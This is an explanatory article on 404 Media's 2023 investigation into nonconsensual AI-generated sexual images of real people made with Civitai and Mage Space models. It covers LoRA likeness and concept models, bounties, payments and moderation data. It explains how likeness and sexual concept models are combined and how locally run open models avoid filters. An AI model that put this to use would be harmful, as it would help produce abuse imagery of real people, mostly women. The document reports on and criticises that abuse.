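# 404 Media's 2023 investigation of AI-generated pornography on Civitai and Mage Space

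## The article, the two sites and the models they offered

On 22 August 2023, the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, an investigation by the journalist Emanuel Maiberg. Maiberg reported that people were using the websites Civitai and Mage Space to make AI-generated nonconsensual intimate imagery. The term means sexual images of an identifiable person, whether real photographs or AI-generated pictures, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Civitai's users share image models, which are programs that turn a written description into a picture. Mage Space runs such models for its customers and sends back the pictures.

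Maiberg described the trade as a supply chain in which model makers scraped photographs from particular Reddit communities, websites earned money from the models and the images, and freely available software made the process easy. 404 Media saw the resulting images on Civitai, on its Discord server, and elsewhere. Based on how many people used these platforms and how many such images they made, Maiberg concluded that the problem was far worse than earlier coverage had suggested.

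Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Maiberg had just founded 404 Media after leaving Motherboard, Vice's technology section, following Vice's bankruptcy and sale, as TheWrap reported in *Top Vice Journalists Launch Tech Publication*. 404 Media's *Archive* shows six articles on the first day besides the welcome post. In that post, the founders promised readers a look inside a community making sexual images of real people "on a massive scale".

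### What open models changed

People made fake sexual pictures of real people before image models existed. They used Photoshop and, from 2017, face-swapping software, which lays a face from one video over the face in another. The word "deepfake" dates from that time, and 404 Media says Cole was the first journalist to uncover the practice. Two years later, a program that replaced the clothes in a photograph of a woman with a generated nude body spread through GitHub, a site for sharing software code. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of the sites that host AI models, that GitHub took copies down. The face-swapping and undressing programs each did one job and needed an existing picture or video to alter.

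The research group CompVis and the companies Runway and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, call it the first open-source foundation model for turning text into images. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a user's written description. Stable Diffusion is a base model, which means a general model that other people download and adapt.

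*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, from open models, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download to their own computer. This difference matters because the developer of a closed model can refuse a request or block a picture, while someone running an open model at home can leave such filters out. That person can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new pictures, to teach it the face of somebody who appears rarely or never in the original training data.

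Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was the same problem as in 2017, but with easier tools. He said the targets had once been people with a large digital footprint, but could now be "anyone with even a modest digital footprint". He added that money gave people one more reason to make and spread the images.

Later evidence supports Farid on the first point, though it does not show how many ordinary people became targets. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that Maiberg had found a Civitai user offering a reward for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Hawkins and colleagues later counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on Civitai, and found that the subjects included Instagram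 users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Their Civitai count relied on the tag "Celebrity", which would likely miss models of someone's classmate or former partner, and it left out models shared in private groups. The study therefore probably understates how many little-known people were among the subjects.

### How a small file changes a large model

Most of these models are small add-ons rather than complete image generators, and the technique behind them explains much of why Civitai grew the way it did.

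A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every number in every grid, so each adapted version takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, low-rank adaptation, and developers later carried it over to image models. Take one matrix and call it W. The method leaves W exactly as it was and learns a correction to add to it:

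W' = W + BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, and multiplying them gives a grid of the same shape as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds 1,000,000 numbers. For a correction with a "rank" of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Each holds 8,000 numbers, so only 16,000 need to be trained and stored, or 1.6% of the original million.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that the number of values in the correction equals the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. The saving therefore grows with the size of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 values, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

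A million numbers computed from 16,000 cannot form just any pattern, though, because every column of BA is a blend of the same eight columns of B. Hu and colleagues guessed that this limit would rarely matter, because adapting an already capable model to a narrow task calls for a fairly simple change. Their tests on four language models supported this guess, with results as good as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions could share one copy of the base model and fit in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes if each were stored whole.

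People call the resulting small file a "LoRA". It is cheap to make and quick to download, and anyone who has the right base model can use it. Because a LoRA is only a correction to the base model, it can be combined with others. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes such updates as "pluggable" and reviews methods for mixing several at once. The survey covers text models, but the same principle applies to image models.

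Wagner and Cetinic found that 94% of the 232,164 items users published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025 were adapters, meaning LoRAs and similar add-ons that need a base model to work. About 4% were complete models.

### Likeness models and concept models

Civitai offered adapted models of two kinds: likeness models, which reproduce the appearance of one real person, and concept models, which reproduce a kind of scene, pose or act without depicting anyone in particular. Users could combine the two, and 404 Media reported that any of the site's models of specific people would work with any of its pornographic ones.

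Wagner and Cetinic put likeness models at about 15% of all adapters on the site, or roughly 33,000. Hawkins and colleagues reached a similar figure by a different method, which is some reassurance that the order of magnitude is right. Both counts come from well over a year after the article; in August 2023 the site held tens of thousands of models in total. Much of the rest of the catalogue had nothing to do with real people, and the tag "anime" appeared on about 30% of everything users shared.

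The distinction matters because of Civitai's rules. By mid-2023 the site allowed pornographic material in general but prohibited sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people. A user could upload a likeness model with a page of ordinary portraits, and an unconnected user could upload a concept model that named nobody, without either breaking the rules. A third person could then combine the two models to make an image the rules forbade, quite possibly on a home computer where no moderator would see it.

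This is hard to moderate. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator might judge a model by the use its maker intends, by misuse that has already come to light, or by the uses its capabilities make likely. Intended use is the easiest to judge, since a title and description often reveal it, but that test fails here because each half can have an acceptable stated purpose. Judging likely use would catch more, but it would also catch someone making fan art of a favourite actor.

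Hawkins and colleagues found that many likeness models carried sexual tags or descriptions, so an attentive moderator could have spotted at least some of them from the page alone. Civitai eventually dealt with the combination of likeness and sexual models by banning likeness models altogether. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) dates the ban to May 2025, and 404 Media covered it in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

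A concept model raises the question of consent even when its output shows nobody recognisable. Maiberg reported that makers trained such models on photographs of real people, scraped from the internet without permission. Those people may never appear in a finished picture, and their complaint is different from that of a person whose face appears in one.

### Model hosts and hosted generators

Civitai was a model host, a site from which users download models that other users have made. Mage Space was a hosted generator, a service that runs the models on its own or rented computers and returns images, so customers need only a web browser.

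This determines what each can control. A model host handles files, so it can examine a file's page and delete the file, but it cannot see what people do with copies they have already downloaded. Gorwa and Veale quote a Civitai user who, fearing a round of removals in 2023, had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites. A hosted generator handles each request, so it can refuse a prompt or check the picture before the customer receives it. If it withdraws a model, customers who relied on its computers can no longer use that model. It also has to pay for a lot of computing, which often means depending on a supplier.

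*Policy or Community?* (2026) describes model hosts such as Civitai as intermediaries in the development of AI. The term is fair, but it doesn't distinguish sharing a model from sharing a single photograph. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people on these sites share tools for making limitless further content.

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded Civitai in 2022. It began as what Maier called a passion project, according to the reporter Sharon Goldman in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, and went online late that year. Its attraction was convenience. Large sample pictures showed at a glance what each model could do, and users could rate, like and comment on one another's work. On Hugging Face, a bigger host for AI models of all kinds, one user complained of not being able to see a model's output at all. By the autumn of 2023 Gorwa and Veale could cite an estimate of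 25 to 30 million visits a month to Civitai. (Those are visits, not people. In November 2023 Civitai reported 10 million monthly visitors and three million registered members.)

Less is on record about Mage Space. ToolJunction's *Mage.space*, a software directory entry and not a strong source, places the company in New York and lists Roi Lee and Gregory Hunkins as its founders. Hugging Face's *Mage.Space* page also lists Hunkins as a member. The directory gives 2019 as the founding year, which would make the company older than Stable Diffusion. The image service was running by December 2022, the original date of Tools for Humans' *Mage Space review* (2022). Two days after Maiberg's article appeared, Özergin (2023), in *Mage Space can be your new right hand*, recommended it to artists as a way to turn text into "captivating digital artworks".

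In August 2023, Civitai hosted models, while Mage Space ran an online image generator. Civitai at first sent users who wanted an image immediately to another company's service, but it added its own generator that autumn. The exact date is unclear. Its November terms of service already covered images "generated onsite", but Voicebot's *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023), from 27 November, still listed the generator among features due by the end of the year. Perhaps Civitai was releasing it in stages. The generator was certainly working by early December, when, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, a company called OctoML was producing images from the prompts Civitai's users typed, using servers rented from Amazon.

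From then on, Civitai continued to distribute files whose later use it could not see, but it also generated images on request. Every request passed through its own systems and those of a supplier. Civitai has kept the generator since, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) show the company adding new models to it in November 2026.

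## What was offered, who was paid and whose images were used

### From scraped pictures to finished images

Maiberg reported that model makers trained concept models on other people's photographs from Reddit communities and on footage from professional pornography. They uploaded the models to Civitai for other users to pair with likeness models, and some of those users posted the results.

The best evidence of where the training images came from is the model makers' own notes, which 404 Media quoted. The maker of one concept model, downloaded more than 75,000 times, wrote that the training images were public ones from Reddit, insisted that the model broke no rules and asked that nobody remove it. The maker of another, with 64,502 downloads, said it was trained entirely on still frames of professional adult actresses. Neither maker claimed, in the quoted passages, to have asked the people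 pictured for permission.

404 Media reported that three more concept models had been downloaded 19,250, 16,000 and 8,854 times. The first set a pose, the second produced an impossible anatomy, and the third was for a particular sexual scene. Users treated the models much like other software. When someone complained that an ordinary phrase in the prompt made one of them fail, its maker apologised and hoped to fix it in an update.

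The five models had about 184,000 downloads between them, which shows real demand. But the total doesn't measure how many people were involved, since one person could download all five, or how many images they made. Most importantly, it doesn't measure how often people combined a concept model with a likeness model, the step that produced nonconsensual intimate imagery.

404 Media's statement about "millions of these images a month" described what the websites allowed people to generate, limited only by clicking speed and computing power. It was not a count of pictures that reporters had examined. A later 404 Media story said that users of Civitai and Mage Space made millions of AI-generated pornographic images, but that category includes pictures of people who don't exist. The reporting establishes that images of real people were easy to make and find, but not how many there were.

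The people depicted were mostly public figures: celebrities, influencers, YouTubers and athletes. 404 Media's follow-up the next month, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, added politicians to the list.

Sex workers were affected differently, because their pictures supplied the bodies, poses and acts. Those who spoke to 404 Media said they were terrified of what this would do to their lives. One adult performer, who works under the name GoAskAlex, promoted her work in some of the Reddit communities that Civitai users scraped. She posted her pictures there to attract customers, and other people used them to build a free tool that could substitute for her work. Performers like her post in public as part of earning a living, so a maker's assurance that the training images were "public" is little evidence of consent.

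Some images on these services did not depict real people. The day after the investigation appeared, 404 Media published a companion story about Mage Space's server on Discord, a chat service, where members had set up channels for different kinds of adult images. An extract in Slashdot's *The Community Pushing AI-Generated Porn To 'the Edge of Knowledge'* describes one channel for images that didn't fit in the others, mainly gore, violence and bizarre fetish scenes. 404 Media called its members a small group of hobbyists making "grotesque images that defy physical reality". Thomas Brooks, a psychologist at New Mexico Highlands University, compared the activity to a game in which people enjoyed working out how to get the picture they wanted and then showing it to strangers.

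Such pictures may disturb people, but a scene with an invented person has no identifiable victim, unlike a fake nude of an athlete. The same Mage Space subscription paid for both kinds of image, so its sales could not have shown how much demand there was for each.

### What money bought

404 Media's headline called the trade a marketplace. In August 2023 that word fitted Mage Space better than Civitai.

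404 Media reported that Mage Space let only paying subscribers generate sexual images and charged them $4 or $15 a month. A subscriber could enter a celebrity's name and a sex act and receive a picture. The company's terms forbade this, and its co-founder Gregory Hunkins told 404 Media that Mage stood against "harmful non-consensual deepfake imagery". But reporters could still find such pictures by searching the site for a celebrity's name and a sex act, and images they had seen during the first investigation were still there.

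Civitai's models were free to download. The company took donations and sold a $5 monthly membership that gave early access to new features and badges to display beside a username, but neither was required to get a model. Civitai benefited from the traffic that sexual models brought, and some members may have paid out of gratitude for them, but at this stage the site was closer to a free exchange supported by voluntary payments. It was also about to receive much larger sums from investors. According to a profile of Maier reposted by AIPressRoom, the company grew from four people to 15 within a year and received $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

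Model makers could earn money elsewhere. A week after the investigation, 404 Media's *Dragon Ball Z-Themed Competition Asks Users to Generate Images* described Tensor.Art, a site launched in May 2023 that hosted both models and an image generator. It ran competitions for model makers. In one, held from 23 July to 5 August, a maker earned a point whenever somebody generated an image with their model, and ten points if that person was new to the site. First prize was a graphics card worth $1,600, and second and third prizes were $1,000 and $500.

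All three winners were already popular on Civitai, and the first-place winner was the most popular maker in its "mature" category, so the prizes went to people from the same community. 404 Media did not report that the winning entries depicted real people. The only content rule was that a model had to be new to Tensor.Art. The August competition did bar celebrity pornography, but the wording left unclear whether the ban covered all pornography or only pornography showing celebrities. 404 Media emailed to ask, but the message bounced.

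Maier had said in July that he respected Tensor.Art for rewarding makers when many other services simply took their work. Civitai then began its own competitions, but accepted only "SFW" (safe for work) models, meaning those without explicit material.

After the August 2023 article came out, Civitai introduced Buzz, an on-site currency that users could earn or buy, and used it to pay makers more directly. In an undated notice, *Creator Compensation*, Civitai announced that 25% of all Buzz spent on its image generator would go to the makers of the models used. In another notice, it let makers charge for early access to a new model and promised them all the Buzz that users spent on it. At first, Buzz could only be spent on the site, but in a trial scheme Civitai paid selected makers money for Buzz they had earned, so customers' dollars could reach makers.

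### Stripe and the performers it refused

Both sites took payments through Stripe, a payment processing company valued at $50 billion. Its standard fee was 2.9% of each transaction plus a flat 30 cents. If Mage Space paid that rate, a $4 subscription gave Stripe:

0.029 × $4 + $0.30 = $0.416

That is about 42 cents, or just over 10% of the payment. On a $15 subscription the fee was about 74 cents, or 5%. 404 Media published no subscriber numbers, so the total fees can't be calculated from its reporting. They may well have been trivial for a company of Stripe's size.

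The complaint was more about Stripe's inconsistency than the amount of money. Stripe's published policy banned adult content and services, including imagery made for a mature audience that showed nudity or explicit sexual acts. On a plain reading, this covered Mage Space's subscriptions even if every person pictured was fictional. Yet Stripe served Mage Space while refusing performers who sold lawful pictures of themselves. GoAskAlex said this limited sex workers' access to their own money while "lining the pockets of those who exploit them".

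Mike Stabile, the director of public affairs at the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, said that Stripe had been among the most aggressive payment companies in refusing consensual adult work. In a report the coalition published that year, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. The coalition represents the people making the complaint, so its figure is not a neutral estimate. Stabile thought the figure was too low because most sex workers didn't try to use Stripe. He also said that performers who couldn't use Stripe to sell directly to their fans had to use platforms and processors that took a much larger share of their income.

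Stripe did not answer 404 Media's questions. When Maiberg reached Stripe's support account on Twitter, the company asked which email address he had used to contact it and then stopped replying. 404 Media disclosed that it used Stripe to collect its own subscription payments.

After the story was published, Stripe cut off WishTender, a wishlist service that sex workers used to receive gifts. 404 Media found that Stripe was still processing payments for Civitai and Mage Space, although it had by then added language about AI-generated content to its policy. Civitai did not lose its card payments until later. One possible defence is that a processor with many customers cannot know what each of them sells, and that an image generator's name doesn't suggest pornography, but this defence was weaker once the story was out.

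### Bounties for models of real people

In the autumn of 2023, Civitai introduced bounties, listings in which a user offers Buzz for something made to order. 404 Media reported the feature in November, but the earliest listing that researchers later collected dates from 15 October.

To post a bounty, a user described what they wanted, attached example images, and set a deadline and a reward in Buzz, which cost one dollar per thousand. Others then submitted entries, and the user chose one or more winners. A bounty let a single customer pay for a model of a particular woman, whereas Tensor.Art's competitions had paid for whatever proved popular.

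404 Media found that many of the early requests focused on celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. Maiberg also found a listing for a private person, which matters even if it was the only one, because it is much harder to think of a good reason for a stranger to pay for a model of someone the public has never heard of. A likeness model of a film star could have innocent uses, such as fan art.

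Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer, learned she was the subject of a bounty. She told 404 Media that she had dealt with misuse of her image for years but had never imagined this. She didn't know what to do about it, since the internet seemed "a place out of control", and she feared the effect on her mental health.

Civitai stated in a notice on some of these listings that, out of respect for the person depicted, it allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use. The notice also gave that person or a legal representative a way to request removal. The non-commercial rule fits awkwardly with a paid commission, because the customer paid to have the model made, even if nobody could sell the pictures afterwards. The removal process helped only people who knew that a listing existed.

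### What users asked for

The fullest evidence on bounties comes from Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. They collected 4,847 listings posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025, every public bounty their software could fully capture. In 84% of them, users had awarded a prize to someone who did the work.

The researchers began with Civitai's own ratings of the example images. They counted a listing as "not safe for work" if any of its images had one of the three strongest ratings, and 43% of listings did. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, classify the other 2,752 listings, checking first for requests about real people, then for adult material, and then for other themes. On a sample of 150 listings, its choices agreed well with a human annotator's, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Including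 listings that asked for adult material only in words raised the "not safe for work" share to 48%.

That share grew over time and passed half of each week's requests by September 2024. It was highest for videos, at 69%. But the category is broad, because the mildest of the three ratings covers both partial nudity and graphic violence. For comparison, the researchers ran the images and text through OpenAI's automatic moderation tool. It flagged 31% of the listings that had images, but only 23% for sexual content.

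About 61% of all bounties asked for a LoRA and 30% asked for finished images, so customers usually wanted a tool they could keep using. The LoRA figure covers bounties on every subject, including anime characters and clothing as well as real people.

To find requests for real people, a human annotator checked each listing that GPT-4.1 had flagged and discarded the mistakes. That left 323, or 6.7% of the total:

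| Person requested | Work-safe example images | Adult example images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 267 | 23 | 290 |
| Men | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| Non-binary people | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 299 | 24 | 323 |

Women were the subject of 90% of these requests. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. This closely matches what 404 Media saw in the first weeks. Overall, only one in fifteen bounties sought real people, which fits less well with 404 Media's remark that "many" did. The early weeks may have been unusual. Ghosh and colleagues also collected only listings that were still public, so their data omit any that Civitai had already deleted.

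The 24 explicit requests are probably an undercount too. GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit images, so it classified listings with adult examples from the title and description alone, and would have missed anyone recognisable only from the pictures. A listing with ordinary portraits was counted as work-safe even if its text asked for something else. The table also sorts requests by how they looked on the page, which is a poor guide to what happened next, because an innocuous request could still lead to explicit images made at home.

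Civitai's notice about real people appeared on 86% of the work-safe requests but only 58% of the explicit ones, where it was most needed. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from 24 listings, ten of which lacked the notice. The more basic problem is that these explicit listings were on the site even though its rules already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that both kinds of request still appeared to be there when they finished the paper, after the May 2025 ban on all likeness models.

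The most active 20% of users requesting real people posted 56% of those bounties. The equivalent share was 53% for work-safe requests generally and 49% for adult ones. The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone posts equally often, to 1, when a single user posts everything. It was 0.45 for real people, 0.41 for work-safe requests and 0.37 for adult ones. These gaps are modest and don't suggest that a few obsessive customers accounted for the trade in likenesses.

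The study's researchers recorded each listing's text, dates, type and responses. Their list of data does not include the size of the reward, so the results show what people wanted but not how much they paid.

Consent came up directly in four of the listings. In three, the customer claimed to want a model of themselves. In the fourth, after other users questioned the ethics of the request, the customer replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such claims are hard to verify, and that even if the woman was his wife, she had no way to confirm that she had agreed.

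## The companies' defences tested against the evidence

Mage Space's main defence was that its terms banned nonconsensual intimate imagery. Civitai had a similar rule, and its founder, Justin Maier, also argued that bad actors were a small part of the site, that the company could not control a model after users downloaded it, and that tolerating pornography had made image models better for everyone.

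### Rules against sexual images of real people

Even when people break a written rule, users can learn from it what the company won't accept, and moderators can use it as grounds to remove a picture or ban its maker. No busy site catches every violation, so a few forbidden pictures wouldn't prove that a company was insincere.

But at Mage Space, 404 Media's reporters could still find them in September 2023 with the site's own search bar, and a moderator could have done the same. The reporters may have searched before co-founder Gregory Hunkins replied, since 404 Media added his statement to the story as an update on 13 September. Their search also can't show whether Mage Space enforced its rule better after that month.

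Civitai's Real People Policy was more specific. It banned sexual and suggestive pictures and held celebrities to a "conservative high school dress code", as Gorwa and Veale report. The company described its enforcement in Sharon Goldman's December 2023 interview with Maier for VentureBeat, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. By its account, software scanned every upload, and if it detected both a likeness model and suggestive content, a human moderator reviewed the picture before it appeared on the site. Maier said half his team worked on moderation. A company representative went further and said that users could not create or post sexual images with likeness models on Civitai.

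Data from the same month contradict that. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images posted up to 15 December 2023. Users had made 50,843 of the images with models of actresses, and Civitai itself had labelled 9.7% of those, or about 4,900, "not safe for work" (NSFW). Some were probably harmless, because labelling software makes mistakes and the researchers counted any image made with a likeness model, even if its maker had blended several models until nobody was recognisable. But the policy also banned merely suggestive pictures, so a mild one could still break it.

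The larger problem was that the policy covered images but not models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai said it believed in everyone's right to their own likeness, but did not explicitly require users to get consent before uploading a model of someone else. According to Gorwa and Veale, human review depended on the uploader declaring that the model represented a real person. Wagner and Cetinic found that many model makers disguised their subjects' names.

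### How much of the site was sexual

Maier had a fair objection to the 60% figure for NSFW content in leaked OctoML documents. He said it came from 50,000 images generated in June 2023, when Civitai was still testing its generator internally. The company said it launched the generator in September. By December, according to Maier, users were generating 3 million images a day, and the company said "less than 20%" of posted content was "PG-13 or above".

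Fifty thousand images are enough to calculate a percentage if they are representative, but early testers may not have behaved like the later public. A more basic problem is that the 60% refers to images people *generated* and the 20% to content they *posted*. Both figures could be true, since someone might generate fifty pictures and post one or none. A person who makes a sexual picture of a real woman also has a good reason to keep it off a site that forbids it, so posted content probably understates how common the disputed images are.

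Maier's figure looks wrong even for posted images. Civitai rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX. Wagner and Cetinic used the ratings of more than 40 million images to calculate the share rated above PG, the same threshold Maier used. That share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of December 2024. They also cite earlier work by Palmini and colleagues, who found 56% in October 2023 and 73% in April 2024.

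| Content measured | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated in internal testing | June 2023 | 60% NSFW | Leaked documents |
| Posted images | October 2023 | 56% above PG | Palmini and colleagues |
| Posted content | December 2023 | Under 20% above PG | Civitai |
| Posted images | April 2024 | 73% above PG | Palmini and colleagues |
| Posted images | December 2024 | 80% above PG | Wagner and Cetinic |

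For all of these figures to be right, the share would have had to fall by almost two-thirds within two months and then more than triple in the next four. Perhaps Civitai counted something besides images, or changed its ratings later. The ratings exaggerate how much pornography there was, since PG-13 covers revealing clothes and violence, and automatic classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. But this does little to support Maier's figure if it relied on the same ratings.

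Wei and colleagues found NSFW tags on 72% of images, but those tags included "sexy attire", so the figure is a poor measure of pornography. As a narrower measure, they ran about 1.5 million of the users' prompts through OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged 27%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Civitai's prompts scored 0.286 on average, against 0.007 for prompts from Midjourney, a closed image generator, and 0.005 for prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. This method misses any sexual picture that came from an innocent-sounding prompt.

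None of this shows how much of the content depicted real people, and on that question the evidence gives Maier some support. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes*, he told Goldman that "these bad actors that are such a small portion" of the site's use were "making us an easy target". In the data that Wei and colleagues collected, likeness models, by Civitai's own labels, were 15.5% of all models but had produced only 5.5% of posted images. They averaged about 11 posted images each, compared with 28 for other models, and had fewer downloads, favourites and tips. Sexual models, by contrast, averaged more than three times as many downloads as non-sexual models.

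Likeness models look less marginal in later counts. Hawkins and colleagues examined 3,072 LoRAs on Civitai for Flux, a base model released in August 2024, excluding those that were rarely used. Likeness models made up 35% of these LoRAs and 21% of their downloads. Across all base models, the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" had 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each.

The highest count comes from 404 Media's July 2025 article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which cited Wagner and Cetinic's research and reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models after banning them that May. Wagner and Cetinic's paper gives 33,804, but its data end in January 2025. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 2,400 new celebrity models in December 2024, and four more months at that rate would bring the total to roughly 43,000. Growth could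 explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

All these researchers counted the posted images, files, labels and downloads they could see on the websites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* has the same limitation. It found more than 29,000 models by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for suggestive words, but a word in a listing doesn't show what anybody did with the model. *Monet* (2026) adds that earlier studies mostly covered one platform and a few categories of harm. Hawkins and colleagues say that the platforms' data cannot provide statistics on how much nonconsensual intimate imagery people generate.

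Even a small share would not show that the problem was minor. If just one in a thousand of the 3 million images generated on Civitai each day had been a sexual picture of a real person, there would still have been 3,000 such pictures a day.

### Responsibility after download

Civitai's most serious defence was that it could not control what people did on their own computers. On this argument, a likeness model has lawful uses, and the host cannot see what people do with it once they have downloaded it, so responsibility for a sexual image belongs to the person who makes it.

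Likeness models have lawful uses, and about nine in ten of the posted images from models of actresses had no NSFW label. But the posted images are a poor guide to private use, because people chose to show them on a site that banned NSFW images of real people.

The point about downloads is also right. Civitai's representative acknowledged that somebody could download a model of Tom Cruise from the site and use it in a generator with weaker filters. Civitai could see little of what people made with downloaded models. Based on the averages in Wei and colleagues' data, likeness models had about 53 downloads for every image posted. The ratio for all other models was almost the same, at 55. People didn't post most of what they made, whatever the subject, so the low rate of posting for likeness models is not in itself a sign of secret abuse. The argument about downloads does not apply to images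 made with Civitai's own generator.

The argument's conclusion is wrong because a user's guilt doesn't make the host innocent. Two parties can share responsibility for the same harm. Gorwa and Veale compare ways of judging a model to legal standards. They match intended use with intent, known misuse with knowledge, and likely use with strict liability, which holds a party responsible for harm regardless of fault. After August 2023, Civitai didn't need to predict how people would use its models, because 404 Media had publicly reported how they were using them.

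That argument is stronger ethically than legally. Under the European rules that Gorwa and Veale describe, a host risks liability only once it knows of specific illegal content in enough detail that a "diligent economic operator" would recognise the problem without a long investigation. A news article about misuse in general would hardly meet that test for any one file. It was also unclear when the law would treat a model as equivalent to an image it could produce.

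A host could tell from the tags or descriptions of some models that they were likely to be used for sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 4,998 of the celebrity models, and one maker warned that a model of an adult actress leaned towards NSFW pictures because of its training images. Explicit tags were much rarer, with 77 models tagged "nude" and 46 tagged "nsfw". For most of the catalogue, a host would have had to rely on the overall pattern, such as that 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted individual women.

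GitHub removed copies of the software that undressed women in photographs but continued to host a face-swapping program, at one stage only for logged-in users. Face-swapping software works on anybody, including a consenting actor, so its host can't know whose permission matters. But a likeness model usually has one subject, often named in the title, so Civitai knew whose consent to ask about. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of that consent before accepting the file.

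Celebrity models brought in little money directly. Users had tipped their makers nearly 1.5 million Buzz, worth about $1,500, for models downloaded almost 15 million times. Civitai presumably gained more from traffic and memberships, but the studies don't show how much of either came from likeness models.

Civitai's choice of features is better evidence against it than the money. It offered bounties, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as unusual among such platforms, and ran a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", as Wagner and Cetinic report. In April 2024 it announced Vault, a private storage feature, saying that "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai you retain access". Civitai could not easily claim to be helpless about downloaded copies while selling or promoting a way to keep deleted ones. Gorwa and Veale thought the feature seemed designed to resist moderation.

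Maier also pointed out that people could ask Civitai to remove their likeness but rarely did. He said the company took down the bounty for a model of Michele Alves after seeing her comments in the press, and never heard from her. Removing it without a request was to Civitai's credit. But people may not know that a model of them exists, so the small number of requests is weak evidence that few object. Complaining could also backfire. When the artist SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation.

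Civitai could refuse files when it wanted to. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Its May 2025 ban showed that it could refuse likeness models as well.

Gorwa and Veale acknowledge that automatic filters remove legitimate work and miss harmful work, and that serious review takes staff that a small company may not have. They still propose scanning model descriptions for warning signs, paying people to search for abusive models, and giving outsiders a standard form for submitting evidence of misuse. A policy also has to be enforced. Hugging Face's policy banned content published without the consent of the people represented, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 likeness models there, against nearly 1,900 in the comparable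 Civitai sample. 404 Media later read Hugging Face's policy as containing no explicit ban on such models.

Banning a model after people have downloaded it does not remove their copies. By July 2025, users had re-uploaded 5,000 of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face. This supports Civitai's claim about downloads, but it is also a reason to refuse such models when they are first uploaded.

### Whether pornography improved the models

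Maier told Goldman that he had grown up Mormon and was "not a huge fan of pornography". He allowed it because he feared that a ban would stunt the community too early, citing the Parable of the Weeds from the Gospel of Matthew. In the parable, servants want to weed a field but are told that this would uproot the wheat too, so they let both grow until the harvest.

Maier also made the same argument on technical grounds. He said that users who wanted better pornography trained models on faces, eyes, hands and genitals, and that other users merged the results into models that drew people better in general. Because the same weights affect many parts of a picture, he said, a model that hadn't properly learned genitals might draw odd-looking fingers. He added that when Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion without a large amount of its original content, the new version "could not render good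 looking people".

This is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and a company that removes a great deal of training data may lose many useful pictures besides the nudes. Other evidence suggests that the improved models may not be better for somebody who wants an ordinary picture of a woman. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai with the single word "woman" and then with "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion itself had a similar but weaker bias. Some of the ten models were built for sexual content, so the test reflects what was popular and not what every improved model would do.

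The evidence better supports Maier's claim that the good and the bad were hard to separate. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of images with NSFW tags came from models that Civitai had not labelled as sexual. The tags are broad, but the figure suggests that deleting every model labelled as sexual would have left most of these images unaffected, because general models could make them too.

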